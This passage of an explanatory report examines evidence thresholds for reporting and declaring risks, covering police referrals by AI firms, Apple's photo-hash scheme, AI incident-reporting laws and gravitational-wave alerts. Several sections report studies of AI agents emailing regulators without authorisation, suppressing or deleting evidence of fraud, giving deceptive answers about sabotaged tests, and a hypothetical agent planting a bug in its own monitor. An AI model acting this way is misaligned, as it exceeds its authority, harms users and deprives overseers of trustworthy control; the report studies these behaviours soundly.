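OpenAI's third-quarter figure implies a much lower actual total, about 800 referrals a year. For the middle row to match that total, reviewers would have to refer only about one in 1,250 of the harmless users they see, and half of the referrals would still be wrong. The real proportion of wrong referrals could be higher or lower, and OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to calculate it.

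Under the rule for a single decision, referring someone with a 7.5% chance of planning violence is worthwhile if staying silent about a real plan is at least 12 times as bad as a wrong referral. But silence leads to deaths only when a referral would have prevented them. If the police could prevent one attack in ten, the attack itself has to be more than 120 times as bad as a wrong referral. Most people would probably accept that ratio when comparing a school shooting with a polite visit from the police.

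Loosening the rule further is harder to justify. Suppose reviewers then refer 95% of the dangerous users they see and 2% of the harmless ones. That adds about 22 correct referrals and 5,000 wrong ones, or more than 220 wrong referrals for each extra correct one. If the police can prevent one attack in ten, an attack has to be over 2,200 times as bad as a wrong referral for the change to be worthwhile. An average across all referrals hides this because it combines the weak cases with the strong ones. A company deciding whether to relax its criteria needs to look at the cases the change would add.

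To do that, it has to know how its referrals turned out. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or any list of measures. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real threat, split by how confident the reviewers had been. That figure would leave out real threats that the company did not refer. The company could estimate those by asking the police, after an attack, whether the attacker had an account that it had flagged and dismissed.

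Companies can also take steps short of calling the police. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone is fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A mistaken alert to a parent can do harm, but it does not send armed officers to the house, so the threshold for it can reasonably be lower.

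### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

Few companies have set a numerical threshold for the evidence they need to make a referral. Apple did so in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect images of child sexual abuse in photos uploaded to its iCloud storage service. Software on the phone would turn each photo into a short code, or hash, designed to stay the same if someone resized or slightly altered the picture. It would then compare the hash with those of abuse images already known to child-safety organisations.

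One match would have had no consequences, because the encryption prevented Apple from examining any matches until an account had about 30. A person at Apple would then review the matching images and, if they were child abuse material, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. OpenAI sends reports of child abuse material to the same body, which reviews them and forwards them to the police. When OpenAI reports a threat of violence, no equivalent organisation reviews the report before it reaches the police.

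Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Its *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) reported three false matches in a test of 100 million ordinary photos. Apple reduced the risk further by flagging an account only when its number of matches reached a threshold. If one photo in a million matched by chance, which is about 30 times the rate in Apple's test, an account with 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but a far smaller chance of having many.

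| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million |
| 8 | less than 1 in a trillion |

A threshold of eight matches would have been enough for this account, and 30 would have been enough for one with more than five million photos. The large margin also meant that someone with 29 known abuse images would have gone unreported.

All of these figures depend on false matches being independent. Near-identical photos taken in quick succession could break that assumption, and so could a deliberate attack. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of the hashing software from Apple's operating system and produced an image with the same hash as a completely different one. In principle, someone could send a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures made to trigger matches. Apple replied that this was not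 the final version and that a second, secret hash on its servers would screen out such fakes. Human review offered another defence. But the one-in-a-trillion figure covered only accidental matches, so it gave users little information about their risk from a deliberate attack.

Most critics were more worried about the list of images Apple's software would search for than about its error rate. Civil-liberties groups argued that a government could force Apple to add political images to the list. The software would find those just as accurately, so a very low rate of false matches would not prevent this misuse. Apple said it would refuse such demands. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, and later acknowledged that scanning everyone's private files could lead to wider surveillance.

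Apple's method also had an advantage that monitors of conversation lack. It searched for copies of known images, so a new family photo could match only by chance. Google also uses software that tries to recognise abuse in new pictures. In 2022, The New York Times described the case of a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. The software flagged the photo, and Google reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

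Conversations about violence are closer to Google's problem than to Apple's. Thirty violent messages from one person are not independent pieces of evidence, because one innocent explanation, such as writing a novel, could account for all of them. Counting them would mostly measure how much the person writes. A numerical threshold for threats would have to apply to a tested probability that the case as a whole is a real threat, which is harder to produce than a count of matching files.

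### AI agents that contact outsiders on their own

At OpenAI, people decide whether to call the police, but an AI agent with access to email could make a report before anyone at the developer or the customer knew. Anthropic described such behaviour in the May 2025 system card for its Claude Opus 4 model. In one test, the model was working for a fictional drug company, found evidence of faked trial data, and emailed the Food and Drug Administration. Its instructions had told it to act boldly in the service of its values, so the test did not show what the model would do in ordinary office work.

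*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied the question more systematically. The researchers staged a range of workplace scenarios in which an agent comes across signs of misconduct while doing a task. They counted it as whistleblowing if the agent told someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. How often this happened varied widely between families of models. Three changes to the set-up also made a difference:

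- Telling the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially.
- Giving it a more complex task lowered the rate.
- Giving it more tools and a detailed workflow to follow also lowered the rate.

If an agent is less likely to report fraud when its task is more complex, it is not applying a consistent threshold to the evidence, because complexity doesn't make fraud less likely or less harmful. A drop in reports when the agent has extra tools is easier to defend, because an agent that can raise a concern internally has a less drastic option than contacting a regulator. But reports could also drop simply because an agent busy following the workflow overlooks the crime.

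Models might also behave differently if they realise that a scenario is a test. Agrawal and colleagues looked for signs of this awareness in the models' answers and internal activity, and found less than in comparable earlier work. That makes the results more believable, though it doesn't rule out the problem.

Agents can also make the opposite error and conceal real wrongdoing. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) put 16 recent models in a simulated company where the agent could protect profits by suppressing evidence of fraud and violence. Most suppressed it, and some refused. This was a single scenario designed to elicit the behaviour, so it doesn't show how often agents would do the same in real use. It does show that discouraging an agent from contacting outsiders isn't enough to make it safe. If an agent deletes evidence rather than just staying silent, wrongdoing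 that someone else could have found later may never be detected.

### Anthropic's rule against unauthorised whistleblowing

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to "basically rule out", for now, reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission, though it accepts that such reporting could in principle be compatible with safety once the model has exhausted other options. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it is working for, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel that an authorized person has given it.

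The constitution gives three reasons for Claude not to report people to outside authorities without authorization: its judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has not set up support for whistleblowing by AI. Several differences it lists elsewhere between Claude and a human professional are also relevant. Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to or see the wider situation, and people try to deceive it with false contexts. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same weights.

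The experiments give these reasons some support. Every crime the agents reported in them was invented, and anyone who can give an agent documents could invent one too, for example to get a rival investigated. The number of copies adds to the danger. Suppose agents handled ten million tasks a day involving company records and wrongly reported a crime in one task out of 100,000. Regulators would then receive 100 false reports every day, whereas an employee with the same error rate might never make one in a career.

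One objection is that the rule removes a protection the public now has. Large frauds usually need the help of many employees, any of whom might talk. If a company replaces those employees with agents that never contact outsiders, there are fewer potential witnesses. The constitution partly acknowledges this, stating that its rule can depart from what an exemplary professional would do.

Authorised channels only partly answer the objection. They work well when a junior manager is falsifying expenses and head office wants to know, but they are much less useful when the people who receive the reports are committing the fraud. The agent can then refuse to continue, which may slow the fraud, but the culprits will learn that it has noticed and can give the work to another model.

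Another objection to an outright ban is that, if the harms of a mistaken report and of staying silent are both finite, reporting becomes the better choice above some probability of wrongdoing. The best reply is that a threshold works only if the agent's probability estimates are reliable. If an agent's confidence in its own accusations shifts with the wording of its instructions or the length of its task list, requiring 99.9% confidence offers little protection. A ban is crude, but a developer can at least check whether a model obeys it.

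That reply supports a temporary ban, and Anthropic presents its rule as temporary. The constitution sets no test for a model to pass before Anthropic relaxes the rule. Such a test could use realistic cases in which investigators already know who, if anyone, was guilty, including cases with planted evidence or innocent explanations, and compare an agent's stated confidence with the truth. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the rule, since few businesses would knowingly install software that might report them to a regulator.

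## Reporting AI incidents and dangerous capabilities

AI companies mostly decide when to report a user to the police, but they have less freedom when their own model is the problem. California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. These laws define their thresholds in words rather than probabilities, and small differences in wording can change the timing of a report by weeks.

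### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces the act, which applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
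- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed.

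New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as California's act, but its reporting deadline runs from a different point. The EU has one reporting duty for makers of the most advanced general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that employers use to screen job applicants. A voluntary code of practice spells out the first duty.

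| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | The four above | The same four | Disrupted infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Similar, but with no separate category for cybersecurity |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough for a "reasonable belief" | Becoming aware that the model was involved, where a causal link is established or reasonably likely | Becoming aware of the incident |
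| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 2, 10 or 15 days, and sooner once a causal link is reasonably likely |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Market regulator in the country where it happened |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Not yet in force | The duty behind it is in force | In force on paper |

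In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU has required companies to report serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce this duty until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies whose models were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

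Article 73, the duty for high-risk systems, formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but a law passed in July postponed the main rules on those systems, including the rules that define them. Until the postponed rules take effect, Article 73 appears to have almost nothing to apply to. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

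The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose a developer learns on day 1 that its model has probably caused a death after escaping control, and its investigators confirm this on day 20. In New York, the report would be due on day 4. California's act doesn't define "discovering", so a cautious lawyer would count from day 1 and file by day 16, but a bolder one could count from the confirmation and file on day 35. The difference in wording accounts for 19 of the 31 days between the earliest and latest dates, and New York's shorter deadline accounts for the other 12. New York's wording is better because a company can't gain time by investigating slowly.

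The laws also differ in which events they cover. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a company that follows the EU code would have five days to report the breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In California, the same theft would not count as a critical safety incident. Near misses get little attention anywhere. Companies that follow the code must include any connected pattern of near misses when they report a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own.

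### Why a confidential report can come sooner

None of these reports is a public declaration, so a developer can justify filing one on much weaker evidence than a public announcement would need. Suppose silence about a real incident does 50 units of harm, and a mistaken confidential report does one unit, mainly by wasting officials' time. By the rule for a single decision, the developer should report if the probability that the incident is real is at least 1/51, or about 2%. If a mistaken public announcement would do 50 units of harm, the threshold for announcing is 50%.

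The laws help limit the harm of a mistaken report. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and let developers amend them. Under Article 73, a company may send an incomplete report first and a full one later (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with European data-breach reporting, where a report doesn't automatically lead to penalties, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

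A company will still tend to set its own threshold too high, because a report embarrasses the company while the harm from silence falls mostly on other people. Fines are meant to correct this, but New York's are small for the companies they apply to. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined under this clause, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of their revenue for a year. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but the clause sets no fine for them.

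Confidentiality can also fail. In California, officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. New York's act extends the exemption to reports that its office sends to other government bodies. Confidential information can also come out in a lawsuit, since a court can order a company to produce its records.

A leaked report looks like a declaration to anyone who doesn't know how weak the evidence for a report can be. "Developer reports loss of control of its model" is an alarming headline, even if the developer put the probability at 2%. People who see the headline may never see later amendments to the report.

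The prospect of a leak also discourages reporting. In the example above, suppose a mistaken report has a one-in-ten chance of leaking and doing as much harm as a mistaken announcement. Its expected harm rises from 1 to 6, and the threshold for reporting rises from 2% to 11%. Developers can reduce the damage by stating in the report how likely they think the incident is and what evidence there is against it, so that a leaked copy includes these caveats.

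Secrecy has a drawback too, because outsiders can't learn from incidents they never hear about. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information on incidents every year from January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may struggle to describe a single incident usefully without revealing whose model was involved.

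### How public databases word an allegation

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news stories, so they list events that no court or regulator has confirmed. The AI Incident Database accepts entries for alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an old one or falls outside the definition. This low threshold for publication suits a research archive, because requiring proof would exclude most incidents and delay the rest by years.

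The database makes up for the low threshold with cautious wording. It describes the developer, the deployer and the people harmed as "alleged", and its headlines often use the same word. The headline on its Tumbler Ridge entry reads that OpenAI "Allegedly Did Not Alert RCMP", the Canadian federal police, before the shooting. But the entry also reproduces the letter in which O'Leary told a Canadian minister that the case had not met OpenAI's threshold for a referral, so OpenAI has admitted what the headline presents as an allegation. Using the same word for everything protects the database against libel claims, but readers can't tell an admitted fact from a disputed one.

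The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to find and classify news reports. The monitor separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm could plausibly follow. Its entry on the same shooting reports that OpenAI was sued over ChatGPT's "alleged role". This wording is more informative because the lawsuits certainly exist and only their claims are in doubt.

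Readers of the AI Incident Database can flag a mistake for its editors, who can correct the entry, and the accused company can have its response added. Corrections to the OECD's monitor depend more on whether news organisations publish their own, since the software works from their coverage. Neither method reaches people who have already copied an entry into a paper or a spreadsheet, so a dated list of changes would help them.

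Database entries can also feed back into official reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that companies following the EU code have to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents. A rumour could therefore enter a database, prompt a precautionary report to a regulator, and return to the press as news that the company had reported an incident. That news would look like confirmation, even though the database entry, the report and the news story all came from the same rumour.

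### Declaring that a model has become dangerous

A developer may also have to declare that a model could do serious harm before it has done any. Many AI companies have written policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Companies can treat this threshold as reached when they have shown that the model is dangerous, or when they can no longer rule that out.

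Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to keep the model from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had ruled out that earlier models crossed the relevant threshold. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed it.

The choice of approach determines which error is more likely. Suppose "cannot rule it out" means a probability above 5%, and "have shown it" means one above 95%. By the formula, declaring under the first standard is justified if silence is 19 times as bad as a false declaration, and under the second if the reverse is true. A company that puts the probability at 30% could truthfully say both that it can't rule out the danger and that it hasn't shown it.

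The lower standard is usually right for adding safeguards. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses, but the company can relax them later. A 5% probability is far too low for telling the public that a model can help build a weapon, since 19 in 20 declarations made at that probability would be false. The statement has to make clear that the company is acting as a precaution and has not found that the model can do this.

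Both standards also depend on how good the tests are. If 20 novices try a dangerous task with a model's help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure below 5% takes 59 novices, all failing. A company with weak tests can therefore almost never rule out danger or show it. If the company would say "we cannot rule it out" about every new model, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and outsiders learn nothing about this particular model from it. A useful announcement would also describe a test result that would have let the company rule out the danger.

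California's act also applies to these statements. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception is valuable because it protects a company that sincerely raises an alarm and turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. They can therefore describe a worrying ability confidentially before any incident occurs.

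### Anthropic's statement about AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the company can meet it through observed or expected progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

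Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, also from November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

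A threshold based on expectations guards against delay because a company can make the declaration before the condition is true. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, a company that waits to observe the full effect may have little time left to respond.

Anthropic's wording also guards against a false declaration about its current models. METR's findings suggest that a substantial acceleration is already visible, which makes that caution look somewhat generous to the company. But they don't prove that Anthropic has met the observed half of its threshold, because well-specified tasks are only part of research, and doubling the speed of improvement on them isn't the same as doubling the speed of research as a whole. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other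 developers move faster.

The statement also calls for care because it appears in a securities filing, which is written for investors who may welcome rapid progress as much as they fear it. A company selling shares also has a legal interest in disclosing every serious risk, which favours cautious statements regardless of the evidence. The statement may still be right, but each motive makes it weaker evidence than the same words from a party with nothing to gain.

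Forecasts are hard to prove wrong unless they include a date. If Anthropic had given a probability that its models would reach a stated speed-up by, say, the end of 2027, anyone could later compare the forecast with the result. With several such forecasts, outsiders could test the company's calibration the same way they would test an election desk's.

### Telling bad intent from confusion

It is harder to prove that a model acted with bad intent than to prove that an incident happened or that a model has a given ability. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues start from an imagined case in which a company catches its coding agent putting a bug in the software that monitors it. This looks like a deliberate attempt to escape oversight, but it could also be one of the strange mistakes that language models often make, and a scheming model needs a very different remedy from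 a confused one.

The strength of an accusation of scheming depends largely on how often models that are not scheming make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is scheming, and that a scheming model would plant a particular bug in one task out of ten. If a confused model would produce the same bug in one task out of 10,000, a scheming model is 1,000 times as likely to produce it, and finding the bug raises the probability of scheming to 50%. If a confused model would produce it in one task out of 100, the probability rises to only 1%.

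Investigators can measure that rate because they can run a model through the same situation many times, which nobody can do with a human suspect. They can also change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes. Singh and colleagues relied mainly on this method, after reading the model's written reasoning for ideas about what to test.

In one case, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had to improve a company's email asking investors for money. While reading the company's files, it came across a legal review showing that the company's main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email without being asked.

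| Version of the scenario | Runs in which the model disclosed the problem |
|---|---|
| Original email to investors | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing troubling | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several possible motives removed together | about 3% |
| Email goes to the company's board | 88% |
| Email goes to a reporter | 29% |
| Email goes to a regulator | 23% |
| Email goes to landlords | 11% |

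Removing the ethical content had about three times as much effect as any other edit that removed a single possible motive, so ethical concerns seem to have been the largest cause. But the model warned investors more often than regulators, which it presumably would not have done if stopping abuses had been its only motive. Singh and colleagues concluded that the recipient's financial stake also mattered. The model's own explanations were a poor guide, since it cited many motives at once and did not cite the ethical one most often.

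The figure for the board may also be high because telling a company's board about a problem is ordinary internal reporting, which a model might do more readily whatever the board's financial stake. The edits also don't isolate motives perfectly. Removing evidence of persecution removes both an ethical reason to speak and a scandal that could cost investors money. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until the researchers had removed several other motives, so testing one factor at a time can miss a real cause.

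In fewer than 10% of runs, the model's output mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers excluded these runs from their main analysis, though the model behaved almost the same way in them as in the rest. This makes it less likely that the model behaved as it did because it detected a test, but a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

In another of their investigations, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gave deceptive answers about sabotaged tests. The investigation traced this to R1's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it. No other model they studied behaved this way. The deception was real, but an announcement based on the transcript that R1 had a hidden plan to undermine the tests would have been false.

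The California and New York acts require developers to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring, but neither act defines the phrase. If the phrase implies intent, a developer could spend months investigating the model's motives before accepting that it has an incident to report. The EU code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which investigators can establish without knowing the motive. The American laws would work better with a similar definition. A developer could then report within days what the model did, and explain why in an amended report.

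Investigators need the original model to find the cause of an incident. If engineers retrain it as soon as they discover the problem, nobody can test how the original behaves under different conditions. Article 73 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this by barring a company from altering a system, before informing the authorities, in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. A developer can fix the public version and still keep an exact copy of the old one, with its instructions and tools, for investigators to test.

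## Staging, checking and withdrawing a declaration

An organisation can publish weak evidence before it is nearly certain, label the evidence as weak, and confirm or withdraw it later. Physicists who detect gravitational waves do this under published rules, and their catalogues of detections show how often the early alerts turn out to be wrong.

### How gravitational-wave alerts work

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space produced when, for example, two black holes or neutron stars merge. The LIGO detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan measure them. The three teams send out joint public alerts so that astronomers can point telescopes at the source before any light from the merger fades. Several programs, called searches, scan the data as it arrives. They give each candidate signal a false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce a candidate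 at least as strong.

LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *Data Analysis*, part of a guide for astronomers, sets two limits on that rate. "Bursts" are short signals of any other shape.

| | Low-significance alert | Significant alert |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each merger search | Two false alarms a day | One in six months |
| Limit for each burst search | Two a day | One in three years |
| Expected false alarms from all merger searches | Up to ten a day | One a month |
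| Expected false alarms from all burst searches | Up to four a day | One a year |
| People check the candidate | No | Yes |
| Formal confirmation or retraction | No | Yes |

These limits applied in the last observing run, which ended in November 2025. The teams are now upgrading the detectors and plan to start another run in mid-January 2027, according to the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *Astronomy with gravitational waves*.

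The guide allows for six merger searches, so limiting each to one false alarm every six months gives about one a month in total. If the number of searches changes, the teams adjust the limit for significant alerts to keep the total at one a month. Any organisation with many monitors could usefully copy this, because the public sees the total number of false alarms.

*Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026) explains that merger alerts give the probability that a candidate is real separately from its false-alarm rate, because the two measure different things. It also describes how the software combines candidates that different searches find within a second of each other, so that one merger doesn't produce several alerts.

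The first alerts go out automatically within one to ten minutes. If the candidate is significant, people examine it, and the teams send a confirmation or a retraction within 24 hours. They send further updates when they can locate the source more precisely. Some searches can detect a merger before it finishes, so their warnings may go out before the collision.

### How many alerts survive

Between April 2024 and January 2025 the merger searches produced 1,820 public alerts, 114 of them significant. The teams retracted nine of the 114, or 8%, according to *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the latest catalogue of detections. *GWTC-4.0* (2025) reports that they retracted 11 of 93, or 12%, in the first part of the same observing run. None of the 20 retracted candidates met even the low-significance limit when the teams later reanalysed the data.

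The share of false alerts was probably higher than the retraction rate. The later analysis confirmed 94 of the 114 significant alerts to a strict standard, leaving 11 neither confirmed nor retracted. Some of those may be real but faint, so the share of false alerts was probably between 8% and 18%. The limit of one false alarm a month allowed for about ten over the period. The actual number was between 6 and 17, not counting three early warnings, which have their own limit. The published rate was therefore about right.

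Low-significance alerts are far less reliable. The later analysis found 161 candidates that were more likely real than not, of which 23 had produced no alert and at least 94 had produced a significant one. That leaves at most 44 such candidates among 1,706 low-significance alerts, or under 3%. LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *Observing Capabilities* warns astronomers that most public alerts don't become confident detections.

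A 3% chance may still interest an astronomer with a small telescope and a free hour. The teams may also upgrade a weak candidate to significant if it convincingly matches another instrument's detection of, for example, a burst of gamma rays. Noise in a gravitational-wave detector can't produce gamma rays, so the match is strong evidence.

Before the teams confirm or retract an alert, software tests the detectors for problems around the time of the candidate signal. If a test flags a problem, the people on duty look at the candidate more closely within about five minutes. Otherwise, they need not examine it further straight away, though volunteers review every candidate later. *LIGO Detector Characterization* (2026) reports that the tests used to share one threshold for flagging a problem. The teams then set a separate threshold for each test, based on its record in the previous part of the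 run, and the tests caught more real problems and flagged fewer spurious ones.

*GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) describes one retraction. On 8 July 2023 a search found what looked like a merger of two black holes, and estimated that noise would produce such a signal only about once in five months. An alert went out, but an image classifier gave a 97.8% probability that the signal was a "blip", a common type of brief detector noise. The teams retracted the alert about 40 minutes after the search found the candidate.

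In the two parts of the run, 13 of the 20 retracted alerts came from full searches, and each of those 13 had been rated significant by only one search. A rule requiring two searches to agree would have prevented all 13, but it would also have delayed or blocked alerts for real signals that only one search can detect. One candidate in the latest catalogue, from 26 May 2024, appears in the results of a single search, which gives it a 97% probability of being real. Publishing first and checking afterwards is reasonable for these teams because a false alert mostly wastes telescope time, but it would be a poor model for accusing someone of a crime.

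### Three false alarms

At about 4:30 p.m. on 21 June 2017, the Los Angeles Times reported that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake had just struck near Santa Barbara. LAist pointed out that nobody had felt it. The story came from Quakebot, a program that turns email alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) into news reports. The earthquake had happened in 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had corrected its location in old records, and the USGS software treated the correction as a new event, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017).

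The alert was dated 29 June 2025, exactly a century after the original earthquake. *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that this date kept most other news organisations from acting on it. A line of code that rejected earthquakes dated in the future would have stopped Quakebot too, without delaying any true report. The USGS announced the mistake on Twitter soon afterwards, but Anchorage Daily News (2017) reports that the correcting email took about an hour. A program that relied only on the emails would have had no reason to withdraw its story until then.

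The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 began when a supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran a drill without warning the officers who sent out alerts. One of them missed or misunderstood the statement that it was a test and believed a missile was coming, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. At 8:07 a.m. the officer sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across the state, telling people that they should take shelter and that it was "not a drill".

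The agency told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20, and the governor shared it at 8:24, after a delay caused by a forgotten Twitter password (MPR News, 2018). Phones and broadcasters did not receive a correction through the original alert systems until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert and 36 minutes after the agency knew it was false.

The agency did not require a second officer to approve the alert. That check would probably have stopped it, because other officers knew that it was a drill. The agency was also not ready to send a correction through the systems that had carried the alert. It has since created a correction template and now requires two officers to validate every alert and test, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated and concluded that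 reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay in correcting it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

ShakeAlert, the USGS earthquake warning system for the American west coast, tries to warn people before strong shaking reaches them. On 4 December 2025, it reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The USGS said the alerts went out at 8:06 a.m., but the system's own record lists the first message at 8:07:09 (ShakeAlert, 2025). People nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the warning, and the USGS cancelled it several minutes later (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*).

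The system needs readings from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, before it sends an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). In this case it had five, all of them wrong. USGS (2026) traced three to faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, one to a broken seismometer and one to local noise in a town. If the software had counted the three readings caused by the communications fault as one, it would have had only three in total, too few to send an alert.

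That rule would delay warnings in places with few sensors. In a real earthquake near Reno, the software would have to wait for more distant stations, and people close to the epicentre could lose seconds of warning. Testing the communications for faults would avoid the delay, but it would catch only the faults that the engineers had thought to test for.

### Choosing the safeguards

The table compares how five safeguards would probably have worked in the three cases.

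| Safeguard | Quakebot | Hawaii | ShakeAlert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | Would have caught the date | No help | Unclear |
| Source with separate data | Would have caught it | A call to the military would have caught it | Would have caught it if stations with a shared fault counted once |
| Human approval | Very likely | Only from someone who knew about the drill | No time |
| Ten-minute hold | Probably | Yes, but dangerous in a real attack | Yes, but the shaking would arrive first |
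| Retraction written in advance | Earlier email correction | Could have saved up to 36 minutes | Small gain |

Separate thresholds let an organisation act early where a mistake does little harm, but outsiders may treat an early stage as the final one. According to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, the USGS emails warned that no seismologist had reviewed them, but Quakebot published its story anyway. A warning in the text doesn't stop software that isn't programmed to use it. When the gravitational-wave teams introduced their two types of alert in March 2023, they added a data field that marks each alert as significant or not, according to LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA's *Change Log* (2025). A telescope's software can use the field to ignore weak candidates.

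A second source adds little if a single fault can affect both sources, as in Florida in 2000. Before counting sources, the people in charge should ask what single failure could have produced all the reports. Requiring a second, independent source causes delay, and some real conditions will only ever appear in one source. An organisation can allow for this by accepting one source for a flag or a referral but requiring two for a declaration.

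**Plausibility checks** are fast and need little computation, but they catch only errors that look wrong. They work best on values that can't be true, such as a future date or a negative number of votes. Rejecting values just because they are unusual is much riskier. A program that discarded any report of an earthquake larger than the last hundred would suppress the report people most needed. It is better to reject only impossible values automatically and send unusual ones to a person.

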